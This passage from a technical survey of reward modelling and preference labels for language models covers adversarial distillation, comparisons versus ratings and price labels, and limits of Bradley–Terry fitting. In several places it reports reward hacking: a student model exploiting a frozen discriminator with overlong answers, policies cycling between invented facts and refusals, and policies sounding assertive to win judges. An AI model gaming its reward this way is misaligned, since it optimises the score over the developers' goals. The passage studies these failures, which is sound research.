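
π(y|x) ∝ p_m(y|x)^(β/(1+β)) · p_h(y|x)^(1/(1+β)).

With a retrained discriminator, the share of outputs containing the anecdote always lies between the original model's rate and the human writers' rate. It is 38% at β = 1, 45% at β = 0.5 and 53% at β = 0.2, and approaches 60% as β shrinks towards zero. A weak penalty therefore leads to closer imitation, as long as training settles down, whereas with a frozen discriminator it leads to exaggeration.

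Chi and colleagues compared the two approaches in an experiment on distillation, which trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a stronger teacher. The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and the researchers had access only to its text. Their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), first fine-tunes the student on the teacher's answers and trains a discriminator to tell the two models' answers apart. It then trains the student by reinforcement learning, with the discriminator's scores as the reward. After each batch, it trains the discriminator on the student's new answers with the Bradley–Terry loss.

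For the frozen version, they fine-tuned the student in the same way, trained a discriminator on its outputs for two passes through the data, and then stopped updating it. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens, while the teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. The student with the retrained discriminator remained stable throughout its run of thousands of steps. Ibarz and colleagues also found lasting exploitation only when they froze the reward model.

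The result fits the theory. Answer length was probably a clue to authorship in the frozen discriminator's training data, and the score kept rewarding longer answers long after the student had passed the teacher's usual length. The KL coefficient was only 0.001, so the penalty constrained the student very little. A stronger penalty might have delayed the failure, but the researchers report no run that combines one with a frozen discriminator.

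Answers still grew longer with retraining. On the main test set, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 414 tokens after GAD, compared with 345 before any distillation and 320 after supervised fine-tuning alone. The researchers also required answers of acceptable length when choosing which version of a student to report.

GPT-4o scored the students' answers against its own on a scale where 50 means equal quality. GAD raised the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 48.7 to 50.8, while supervised fine-tuning raised it to 49.2. The 14-billion-parameter student's score rose with GAD from 50.0 to 52.1, slightly above the teacher's 51.7. In nearly all comparisons with the original models and the supervised students, human judges preferred the GAD student more than half the time and the other model less than 30% of the time.

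The discriminator's task needs to be neither too easy nor too hard. When Chi and colleagues skipped the student's initial fine-tuning, the student's answers were so unlike the teacher's that the discriminator could easily separate them, and the final score fell from 50.8 to 49.7. When they skipped the discriminator's initial training instead, the score fell to 49.0, slightly below supervised fine-tuning. A larger discriminator didn't help. Pairing old forum posts with a modern chatbot's answers could cause the same problem, since the two may be just as easy to tell apart.

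### Keeping the policy's old outputs

A discriminator trained only on the policy's latest outputs can stop detecting earlier failures. Suppose the policy gets high scores by inventing facts, then switches to unhelpful refusals once the discriminator learns to penalise invented facts. After enough training on refusals, the discriminator may no longer penalise invented facts, so the policy can go back to them.

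Cai and colleagues saw cycles of this kind. They used one language model as both the policy and the critic, their name for the discriminator. The critic reads an expert answer and a policy answer, reasons about them, and picks one or declares a tie. Half of its training examples come from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without the store, the critic's reward swung widely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic called every pair a tie, which stopped the policy from learning. The policy trained without the store scored 35.4% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 41.3% for the full method and 29.6% for the starting model. In the poetry task, the rewards oscillated even with the store, although the policy's results improved overall.

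Ma and colleagues studied this remedy on its own by adding it to GAD. They drew half of each discriminator batch from the 4,096 most recent comparisons, without making the batch larger. The student still learned only from its new answers.

Their worked example shows why this should help. Suppose the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student's latest version does the reverse. If all the student outputs used to train the discriminator come from that version, it scores A higher than B by log 16, or 2.77. If other recent versions gave each answer half the time, drawing half of the student outputs from them reduces the gap to 2.01. A still scores higher, but the reward is less sensitive to what may be a passing change in the student.

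The stored comparisons raised average scores by 1.0 to 2.0 points over ordinary GAD, across two students and three language-model judges. The gain was small but appeared in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set. In the one run examined closely, the discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance once instead of six times.

An older method avoids the separate discriminator. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, introduced SPIN, which applies a loss like that of DPO to pairs of a dataset answer and the model's own answer. After each round, the updated model writes new answers to be rejected and also becomes the new reference. Chen and colleagues prove that the ideal result of a round is

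p_new(y|x) ∝ p_old(y|x) · (p_data(y|x) / p_old(y|x))^(1/λ),

which is the frozen-discriminator solution with λ in the role of β. If every round reached this ideal, a small λ would make the model overshoot. At λ = 0.5, the anecdote's frequency would jump from 20% to 90%, then back to 20%, and so on. Below 0.5, the swings would grow with each round. Real training stops well short of the ideal, and Chen and colleagues recommend a larger λ as the model approaches its target.

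In one experiment, training on new rejected answers improved a 7-billion-parameter model more than extra training on old ones. The first round raised the model's average on six benchmarks by 2.66 points, and the second added 1.32. With longer training on the first round's answers, the average levelled off below the second round's result. Later rounds brought smaller gains, and the average rose from 58.14 to 63.16 over all rounds.

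Chen and colleagues used dialogues produced with OpenAI's models as their preferred texts, although they describe these as human data. The preferred texts in both GAD studies came from GPT-5-Chat. Of these language experiments, only Cai and colleagues' poetry task used human writing, and they did not try a frozen critic. The evidence against freezing the discriminator therefore comes from model-written text. There is little reason to expect a frozen discriminator to do better with human writing, because human writing is more varied and usually differs more from a model's output, which gives the discriminator more superficial clues to reward.

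Retraining the discriminator also cannot remove the limit set by the preferred texts. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed target distribution limits the model's performance. Even a perfectly retrained discriminator stops giving useful rewards once the policy's writing matches the preferred texts, including their mistakes. To improve further, the policy needs labels based on what a text says, regardless of who wrote it.

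## Choosing the label: comparisons, graded comparisons, ratings and prices

Labelling responses by their content requires someone to read them, and the developer has to decide what to ask that reader. Researchers have tried four main kinds of question.

| Label | Question for the labeller | What the corpus stores | Loss that fits it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Which response is better? | The winner, or a tie | Cross-entropy on the difference in scores |
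| Graded comparison | Which is better, and is it slightly better, better or much better? | The winner and the step | Cross-entropy with a fractional label, a margin or a weight |
| Rating | How good is this response, from 1 to 5? | A number for each response | Squared error on the score |
| Price | What is the most you would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one? | An amount for each pair | Squared error on the difference in scores |

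Comparisons can be quick. In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds to compare two short clips. At the US minimum wage, 5,000 labels cost about $36, not much more than the $25 of computing for the same run. Contractors could also call two clips equally good, which counted as half a vote for each, or impossible to compare, in which case the researchers dropped the pair. Text takes longer to read, and Ziegler and colleagues offered four responses at a time partly so that people could read the prompt once and judge several responses.

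Ratings need fewer judgements when a prompt has many responses. Rating five responses takes five judgements, while comparing every pair takes ten. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had GPT-3.5-Turbo label the same responses both ways. They paid $150 for 24,600 ratings, or 0.6 cents each, and $600 for 46,500 comparisons, or 1.3 cents each. Every comparison took two queries, one for each order of the responses, because the model's answer could depend on which response came first.

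### Why comparisons became the standard

The usual argument for comparisons is that people give them more consistently than numbers. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons mainly for this reason, and noticed the difference especially with simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues likewise found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent, fine-grained scores to text. In synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as numbers. Both papers mention these findings only briefly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) objects that researchers had promoted pairwise preferences for summarisation and language modelling without evaluating their reliability.

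Even comparisons are noisy. When Ziegler and his co-authors picked the best of four texts themselves, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their hired labellers 46% of the time on summaries and 38% on positive sentiment.

Comparisons can also be easier to learn from. Christiano and colleagues tested this by fitting the reward model to each clip's true total reward, taken from the simulator, using squared error. In simulated robotics, comparisons worked much better than true totals. In Atari games, the two methods gave clearly different results, but neither was consistently better.

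The researchers attribute this to the rewards in the robotics tasks, which varied widely in size and so were hard to predict. The slope of a squared error is twice the error, so the slope for a clip whose predicted score is off by 50 is 50 times as large as for a clip that is off by 1. Clips with very large rewards can therefore dominate training even if the model already ranks them correctly. The slope of the comparison loss never exceeds 1, however far apart two clips are. In Atari, the researchers had clipped the rewards, so the reward model effectively had to predict only their sign. Clipping would not have suited the robotics tasks, where the relative sizes of rewards matter for learning.

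The true scores in this test were exact and didn't come from people, so human inconsistency can't explain why they did worse than the comparisons, which contained less information. A developer with scores of very different sizes might avoid the problem by rescaling them or using a loss that grows more slowly with the error.

### Ratings and comparisons in translation

*Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) compared human ratings with human comparisons and examined how the difference affected reinforcement learning. The researchers translated German sentences from TED talks into English with two models, one general and one adapted to such talks. They chose 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but very different in quality, according to an automatic measure. Sixteen students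 rated the 800 translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen students chose the better translation in each pair or stated no preference. Both groups saw a quarter of the items twice, so the researchers could check whether each person's answers were consistent.

The table gives agreement as Krippendorff's α, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

| | Five-point ratings | Comparisons |
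|---|---|---|
| Agreement between people | 0.23, or 0.28 after standardising | 0.24 |
| Agreement of people with themselves | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Agreement between the most self-consistent people | 0.51 (8 people) | 0.39 (5 people) |
| Rank correlation of the learned scores with translation quality | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Translation score after reinforcement learning (27.0 before) | 28.1 | 27.8 |

The researchers standardised the ratings by subtracting each person's average and dividing by the spread of that person's ratings. This significantly improved agreement, which suggests that people used different parts of the scale. People were more consistent with themselves when making comparisons, but the difference was not statistically significant in such small groups. People also found comparisons slightly easier, scoring them 5.7 against 4.8 for ratings on a scale from 1 (very difficult) to 10 (very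 easy). Raters had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other, while those making comparisons struggled when two translations were similar or similarly bad.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained a small neural network on each set of labels. They fitted one to the average standardised ratings using squared error, and the other to the share of people who preferred each translation using the Bradley–Terry model. Because there were few human labels, about four-fifths of the training batches came from 90,000 other translations with automatic scores. They tested both networks on 1,314 new translations, measuring quality by how few edits each needed to match a human reference translation. The network trained on ratings ranked them better, but neither ranked them well.

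In the last step, the researchers used each network as a frozen reward model to train the general translation model. They sampled from the policy with low randomness to keep its outputs close to the text the reward model was trained on. Training against the ratings-based reward model raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a 100-point scale, by 1.1 points. Training against the comparison-based reward model raised it by 0.8 points, and training directly on the 800 rated translations, with no reward model, raised it by 0.5.

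Kreutzer and colleagues link the better result for ratings to their reliability after standardising. But ratings had a similar advantage when the researchers computed both kinds of label from the reference translations, without human noise, with correlations of 0.26 for ratings and 0.13 for comparisons. This suggests that ratings helped mainly because they gave every translation a score, while a comparison gave only a winner. The final difference of 0.3 points is a weak basis for choosing a label today, because the networks were far weaker than reward models built from large language models, and these newer models may extract more from comparisons.

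The students also paid attention, which ordinary users may not do. An earlier attempt to improve a translation system with 148,000 ratings on a five-star scale from users of an e-commerce site failed, and Kreutzer and colleagues suspected the ratings were too unreliable.

### Personal scales and conflicting answers

Suppose one rater's scores average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another's average 3 with a standard deviation of 1. A rating of 4 is one standard deviation below the first rater's average and one above the second's. A reward model trained on the raw numbers would treat the two ratings as equal. Standardising each rater's scores fixes this if both people rated similar material, but if the first rater saw better responses, it removes a real difference in quality.

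Raters also tend to give high scores. Bansal and colleagues collected ratings from 1 to 7 for responses by a 7-billion-parameter model, and about 80% were above 4. People often gave a 7, while GPT-3.5-Turbo mostly gave 5 or 6 and gave a 7 less than 5% of the time. When two responses have the top rating, the labels can't show which is better.

The same researchers independently collected human comparisons of the same responses. For about 60% of 500 pairs, the ratings implied a different result from the direct comparison, but most of these disagreements involved a tie. In 45% of all pairs, one method gave a tie and the other a winner, and the two methods picked opposite winners in only 14%.

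Ordinary noise could explain much of the conflict between ratings and comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found 62.7% agreement between people on comparisons alone, giving half a point when one answer was a tie and the other was not. Under the same rule, ratings and comparisons agreed 63% of the time, so asking for a rating instead of a comparison changed the answers about as much as asking a different person.

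Which kind of label did better depended on the test. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's comparisons and another on its ratings, then used each to pick the best of 64 responses. Human judges who compared the chosen responses with those of an older OpenAI model preferred them 45.1% of the time with the comparison-trained reward model and 39.2% with the rating-trained one, against 33.9% without any selection. When the judges gave ratings instead, the rating-trained reward model did slightly better, with a gain of 5.0 points against 4.3. A developer who tests with comparisons may therefore favour comparison labels only because the test resembles them.

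### When language models do the labelling

Style biases language models' judgments more when they compare two texts than when they score each one alone. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (*Pairwise or Pointwise?*, 2025) tested four open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters as judges. For each pair of chatbot responses, they recorded which one the judge preferred, then had another model rewrite the loser to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the responses, and in 9% when it scored them separately.

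In another test, both responses in each pair followed all the formatting instructions, and the judges were told to consider nothing else. When they scored the responses separately, they gave both the same score for 85% to 93% of pairs. When they compared the responses directly, they declared a tie only 2% to 7% of the time, although the prompt allowed ties. Separate scoring was clearly better here. In general, though, a low flip rate is reassuring only if the scores still respond to real differences, because a judge that gives nearly everything the same score will seldom change its verdict.

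*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a similar pattern in two judges. On a 10-point scale, the average difference between two responses was only 0.19 points for GPT-4o-mini and 0.36 for GPT-4.1-mini, and neither judge scored one set of responses significantly higher overall. When asked to compare the responses, the judges still picked winners, and often picked a different one when asked again.

Random verdicts on nearly equal responses do limited harm, given enough data, because they lead the reward model to score both responses about the same. The distractions that Tripathi and colleagues found are more serious because they consistently favour one kind of response. If the more assertive of two equally good responses usually wins, the reward model learns to reward assertiveness, and the policy can raise its score by sounding more certain.

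### Graded comparisons

In a graded comparison, the labeller still compares two texts but can say that the difference is small. Developers often discard this information. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team collected four strengths of preference, then treated the top two as the same and dropped all pairs with weaker preferences.

Liu and colleagues instead turn each step into a number Z between 0 and 1, which stands for the share of people who would prefer the first response. The loss for a pair is

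−Z · log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) − (1 − Z) · log σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)).

The loss is lowest when the gap between the scores is log(Z / (1 − Z)). A tie has Z = 0.5 and a best gap of 0. If "slightly better" means Z = 0.75, the best gap is about 1.1. An unqualified "better" has Z = 1, for which no finite gap is best, as with ordinary comparisons.

The researchers recommend telling labellers what the words mean, for example that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer the response. The percentage chosen can change the best gap more than threefold. Their own experiments used 80%, which gives a best gap of 1.39, while the conference summary of *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* uses 60% as its example, which gives 0.41.

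Finer steps reduce noise, provided the average label still equals the true share of people who prefer the first response. Suppose that share is 80%. A labeller with two options should then answer 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, which gives the label a variance of 0.16. With a tie option, the labeller can answer 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. If the scale includes a step at 0.8, the variance can fall to zero. Liu and colleagues prove that such labels leave the expected loss unchanged and make the reward model less prone to fit noise.

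The researchers tested this on about 80,000 pairs with two small language models. A larger reward model supplied the true share for each pair, and they drew labels from that share on scales of two, three or five steps.

| RewardBench accuracy | Two steps | Three steps | Five steps | Exact share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 76.7% | 80.2% | 81.0% | 81.9% |
| Gemma, 2 billion parameters | 82.4% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 87.0% |

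Most of the gain came from adding a tie option. On new pairs from the same source as the training data, accuracy rose by less than half a point from two steps to five. The researchers also held the number of pairs at 32,768 and replaced some clear preferences with ties. This usually helped on pairs from the same source, but the results on RewardBench were mixed.

These labels were constructed to meet the condition on averages, but labels from people might not meet it. Someone who says "slightly better" is probably thinking about the texts rather than estimating how many others would agree. For example, nearly everyone may prefer a response without a spelling mistake, even though the improvement is tiny. Under this scheme, such a pair gets Z close to 1 and a large gap in reward.

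### Ratings and preferences for the same responses

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a fair test of ratings against graded comparisons. Annotators working for Nvidia read a prompt and two responses, rated each response on several five-point scales, and then said which was slightly better, better or much better. They could not choose a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Three to five people labelled most pairs.

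Strength of preference correlated at 0.90 with the difference in helpfulness ratings, perhaps because people gave the ratings and the preference in one sitting and kept them consistent. But people still preferred one response overall in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, so the comparison captured differences that a five-point scale was too coarse to record.

Agreement on the raw preferences was moderate, with a weighted kappa of 0.49. Like α, this measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The researchers raised it to 0.88 by keeping the three most similar labels for each pair, dropping the 10% of pairs where even those three labels were far apart, and dropping another 22% where the three averaged out to no preference. Much of that rise is automatic, since the procedure selects for agreement. It also adds to the cost of labelling, because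 nearly a third of the labelled pairs were not used for training.

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of using the strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". The margin loss,

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) − m),

pushes for a wider gap when the preference is stronger. The scaled loss,

−m · log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

has the same effect as including a "much better" pair three times. It makes the model work harder to get that pair right, without specifying how large the gap should be.

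| Labels and loss, with the same 70-billion-parameter starting model | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Comparisons, order only | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons, margin loss | 91.5 |
| Graded comparisons, scaled loss | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness ratings, squared error | 93.0 |
| Helpfulness ratings first, then graded comparisons with the scaled loss | 93.7 |

The researchers concluded that ratings and comparisons work about equally well if the loss makes good use of the strength of preference. Using both gave the best result, so the two kinds of label seem to contain partly different information. In early experiments, reward models trained on comparisons converted from ratings did worse than those trained on comparisons collected directly. The researchers thought this was because people have different expectations when they rate responses one at a time.

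RewardBench tests only the order of a reward model's scores, so a model could do very well on it while getting the sizes of the gaps between scores badly wrong. Ratings and strengths of preference are supposed to supply information about those sizes.

### Prices

Whitfill and Slocum wanted labels that measure how much better one response is than another, because they had proved that no method can always find the best policy from the order of responses alone. They collected more than 25,000 judgements on responses from Chatbot Arena, where users compare chatbots, and from an Anthropic preference dataset. Labellers chose the better response and entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one. For some of the labels, they instead valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

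Five people, a mix of undergraduates and experienced freelancers, did the labelling for about $15 an hour plus bonuses for agreeing with one another. They reported that naming a price made each item take 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison. If so, collecting prices adds very little to the cost of labelling. But that estimate is informal, and thinking hard about a price could take much longer.

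The amounts seem sensible in Whitfill and Slocum's examples. One labeller valued an improvement at 6.34 when the worse response to a question about data structures was a spreadsheet error message. Another improvement was worth only 0.13, because both responses explained "nuclear family" correctly and the better one was just more formal and informative.

People differ in how freely they spend, so Whitfill and Slocum divided each person's prices by their standard deviation. This has the same weakness as standardising ratings. Each training item had only one labeller, so a wide spread could mean that the person spent imaginary money freely or that their items differed more in quality. On a small separate set, the labellers' agreement was about 67%, but the researchers don't say whether that figure covers the amounts or only the choice of winner.

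Whitfill and Slocum defend relying on stated, unpaid prices by citing a review of economic experiments, from which they conclude that stated and paid amounts usually don't differ greatly. Those experiments dealt with goods that people could actually buy, and people are less used to buying slightly better chatbot answers. The scaling would remove the error if everyone overstated their prices by the same factor, but it would not help if people overstated the value of some kinds of improvement more than others.

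To check that the prices were more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the prices and another on only the ranking of the responses, using a version of DPO for each. They then compared the reward gaps implied by each model with held-out prices. The squared error was 56% lower for the model trained on prices, which shows that the prices contain learnable information that the ranking doesn't. But the test favours that model, because it was trained to predict prices named by the same five people. Some of what it learned may be their habits in naming prices, and only a test with new labellers could separate those habits from a shared sense of how much each improvement matters.

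## What comparison-only labels cannot tell the policy

Improvements to a policy compete with each other because the same network weights serve every prompt and the KL penalty discourages every change. Choosing which improvements to give up requires information about how much better one response is than another, as well as which is better. If the policy could learn the best response to every prompt, the order of the responses would be enough.

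To look for this competition, Whitfill and Slocum tracked the loss on 100 validation pairs during an ordinary DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Some of those increases may reflect poor generalisation to new pairs rather than conflict between prompts.

### Two improvements with the same score

In an example adapted from Whitfill and Slocum, one pair of responses differs only by an obvious spelling mistake. In another pair, one response gives sound medical advice and the other contains a dangerous error. If 99% of people choose the better response in each pair, the Bradley–Terry model assigns both improvements the same reward gap, log(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6.

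Suppose the medical correction is really worth 100 and each spelling correction is worth 0.2. Policy A corrects the medical error, while policy B corrects the spelling on two other prompts. A is therefore worth 100 and B 0.4, but the reward model assigns 4.6 to A and 9.2 to B, so reinforcement learning would favour B.

The KL penalty leads to a similar mistake even when the policy can make both corrections. Suppose the starting model gives the better and worse responses equally often, and β = 1. Under the fitted rewards, the best policy gives the better response 99% of the time on both prompts, with a KL divergence from the starting model of 0.64 on each. Under the true values, it would almost always give the sound medical advice but use the correct spelling only 55% of the time, with a divergence of 0.005 on the spelling prompt. Training on the fitted rewards therefore moves the policy more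 than a hundred times as far on spelling, measured by KL divergence, as the improvement justifies.

The gap of 4.6 exists only because 1% of people choose the worse response. Without such mistakes, and with one label per pair, both gaps grow without limit. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, guarantee a finite solution by adding a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squared scores. For a single pair with a noiseless label, the best gap g then satisfies

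1 − σ(g) = λg/2,

which gives a gap of 2.1 at λ = 0.1, 3.9 at λ = 0.01 and 5.8 at λ = 0.001. The developer's choice of λ sets the gap, and it is the same for the spelling mistake as for the medical error. Stopping training early also keeps gaps finite, but how far they have grown by then depends on how easily the network separates the responses, which need not match how much the difference matters.

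### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method that receives only comparison labels, however many, can pick the best available policy for every possible preference and set of policies.

The proof needs only two policies, which differ on two prompts. Policy A is better on a medical question, and policy B is better on a request for a poem. Two developers agree on which response is better for each prompt, but one cares more about medicine and prefers A overall, while the other cares more about poetry and prefers B. If each developer labels the responses without error, their datasets are identical. A deterministic training method therefore returns the same policy for both, which is wrong for one of them. A method that chooses at random can't pick the right policy more than half the time for both developers, because the probabilities of picking A and B can't both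 exceed one half.

Each dataset reflects one developer's preferences, so the theorem doesn't depend on labellers disagreeing. It shows that comparison labels can't guarantee that a trained policy makes the right trade-off, but it doesn't show how often the policy makes the wrong one.

Whitfill and Slocum also work out what information would be enough. Adding a constant to all the rewards for a prompt doesn't change the ranking of policies, and neither does multiplying every reward by the same positive number. Multiplying by a different number for each prompt can change the ranking, because it changes how much each prompt counts, so the labels need to put all prompts on a common scale. Accurate prices do this, and Whitfill and Slocum prove that fitting a reward model to enough of them identifies the best policy, provided a dollar is always worth the same. Asking people to compare whole policies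 would also show which prompts matter more, but Whitfill and Slocum estimate that a person might need weeks to choose between two chatbots.

### When noisy choices reveal size

Defenders of comparison labels can reply that labelling mistakes carry information about the size of the quality gap, because people make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. If the chance of a mistake follows a logistic curve with the same scale for every prompt, the Bradley–Terry model can recover every gap on a common scale, given enough data.

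*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows what happens if the amount of noise, q(x), varies by prompt. The chance of choosing y₁ over y₂ becomes

σ((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) / q(x)),

so comparisons reveal only the gap divided by the noise. A spelling correction worth 0.2 with noise of 0.044 gives a 99% preference, and so does a medical correction worth 100 with noise of 21.8. Such a difference in noise is plausible, since anyone can see a spelling mistake but few people can reliably judge medical advice. It amounts to multiplying the rewards by a different number for each prompt, which changes the best policy.

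There is some evidence that real preferences don't meet the condition. In *WorldJen* (2026), a benchmark for video generators, different annotators agreed on 66.9% of pairs, while one annotator who labelled all 750 pairs twice gave the same answer 89.7% of the time. The second figure comes from one person judging videos, but the gap suggests that much of the apparent noise in pooled labels comes from stable differences between people. A 67% preference may then reflect how many people hold each view rather than how strongly anyone holds it.

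In the Bradley–Terry model, the win rates of A over B and B over C also determine the win rate of A over C. If the first two are both 73%, the third must be 88%. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that preferences fit the model if and only if they could have come from a corpus in which the winner and loser for each prompt were drawn independently. They warn that the model may fail when someone creates the winning response by editing the losing one, which is how a developer would naturally build pairs like the spelling and medical examples.

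Whitfill and Slocum's price labels are weak further evidence. They argue that the prices should follow a logistic distribution under the Bradley–Terry model, whereas the real distribution had a sharper peak and thinner tails. But the model describes noise in repeated judgements of the same pair. The prices came from thousands of different pairs, so their distribution also depends on which pairs the researchers chose.

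### Policies trained on size and on order

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments to test whether labels that include the size of a preference lead to better policies. In each, they compared standard DPO with a version that puts DPO's expression for the reward into the squared-error loss for price labels.

The simplest experiment used two policies that differed on only three prompts, so that labellers could judge each policy as a whole. Labellers compared and priced the responses to each prompt, then said which policy they preferred overall. Training adjusted only the share of each policy in a blend, and succeeded if it gave more weight to the preferred policy. Training on prices succeeded in 90.3% of 401 cases, compared with 83.3% for training on order alone. The two methods favoured different policies in only 48 cases, where training on prices succeeded 91.7% of the time and training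 on order 33.3%. These two rates add up to more than 100% because either choice counted as a success if the labeller had no preference.

This experiment is the most direct evidence that prices can resolve trade-offs between prompts. However, the same people gave both the prices and the overall judgements, and they may have tried to keep them consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one with promising results, which may exaggerate the difference.

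In a test with a real language model, a Skywork reward model trained further on a price dataset supplied the true rewards. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model was fine-tuned on either the exact difference between two responses' true rewards or only the sign of that difference. Training on exact differences gave about 50% higher true reward, measured from the starting model's level. It did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after more than 14,000. The methods performed about equally on pairs with small differences, and the advantage of training on exact differences grew with the size of the difference.

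Whitfill and Slocum conclude that labels showing the size of a preference would be worth collecting even if a developer could get only a tenth as many of them. That conclusion depends on the labels having no noise. The same scorer supplied the sizes and judged the results, so the experiment shows the value of perfect information about size, which the prices people give can't provide.

In the last experiment, they trained the same language model on their human price labels.

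| Measure | Trained on order | Trained on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the preferred response | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by price | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Same, pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a chat benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

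The price-trained model did better on substance and worse on style, with almost no change in the unweighted total, as one would expect if prices shift effort towards important improvements. But both models were close to chance on that total and rarely beat GPT-4. The results were also sensitive to β. At β = 0.01, the unweighted score was 65.0% with prices and 50.0% without, while at β = 0.25 both models scored 34.0%, well below chance. Whitfill and Slocum report no margins of error for this experiment. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods differed by less than half a point.

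All three experiments trained the policy directly on labelled pairs. The reward model in the second experiment only supplied the labels and graded the results. Whitfill and Slocum did not use it to train a policy with reinforcement learning, so the experiments don't show whether sizes learned from prices remain accurate on the new responses such a policy would write. In theory, DPO and RLHF have the same solution, but *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) finds that this depends on a condition that often fails. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the reference model and β = 0.1, 45.5% of preference pairs violated the condition. The reference model often gave the rejected response so much more probability than the preferred one that the reward gap could not make up the difference.

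### What pooled comparisons recover

Different people usually label different parts of a corpus, and the reward model's input doesn't include who gave each label. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot that advises students on university applications. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for students from low-income families. A minority needs the information badly. If mentioning the grant gives 20% of users 10 units of utility and takes 1 unit from the other 80%, the average gain is 1.2 units. But only 20% of comparisons favour mentioning the grant, so the Bradley–Terry model scores mentioning it 1.4 lower than leaving it out.

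Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting score from the eighteenth century. A response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to another response drawn from the corpus. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give a short proof. At the lowest loss, raising or lowering the score of response y can't improve the fit, which requires

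average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y preferred to z).

The right-hand side is the Borda count of y. The left-hand side increases with r(y), so the response with the higher Borda count must have the higher score. This assumes unlimited data and a reward model that can give each response any score.

The Borda count can rank responses differently from their average value, even when most people choose the response with the higher average value in every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case where this happens and the fitted scores put some responses in the wrong order. They also prove that no method can always recover the order of average values from pooled comparisons. The Borda order and the average-value order agree if personal differences add the same kind of random variation to every response.

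Fitting a reward model to each person's actual values with squared error would recover the average, which is a theoretical argument for cardinal labels. But people with extreme preferences strongly influence an average, and Siththaranjan and colleagues caution that catering to them could be dangerous. Scaling price labels by each person's standard deviation limits this influence but also removes real differences in how much people care.

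The same researchers studied pooling in an Anthropic dataset where half the labels record which response is more helpful and half record which is more harmless. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4% of prompts, compared with 3.7% for a model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both. The harmlessness model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness, so neither half was enough alone. The combined labels didn't record how much helpfulness to give up to avoid a given amount of harm.

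Siththaranjan and colleagues fixed part of the problem without new labels. They trained reward models on the same comparisons to predict a range of possible scores for each response, then ranked responses by the bottom of the range, so that disagreement about a response lowered its rank. In the better version, this reduced the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%. Accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary reward model.

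Pukdee and colleagues describe more generally what the fit recovers when preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model. Apart from a constant, the loss equals

average over compared pairs of KL(true win rate ‖ predicted win rate).

Training finds the Bradley–Terry win rates closest to those in the labels, weighting each pair by how often it appears in the corpus. If the Bradley–Terry model were correct, those weights wouldn't matter given unlimited data. When it is wrong, two corpora with different pairs can lead to different rewards even if the same people label both.

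In a test with simulated preferences, the average error in predicted win rates after 131,072 comparisons was 2.8 percentage points when the preferences followed the Bradley–Terry model and 6.6 when they didn't. The learned scores approached the closest possible fit in both cases, so the difference came mainly from the Bradley–Terry model rather than from a shortage of data.

### Distortion: how much value the policy can lose

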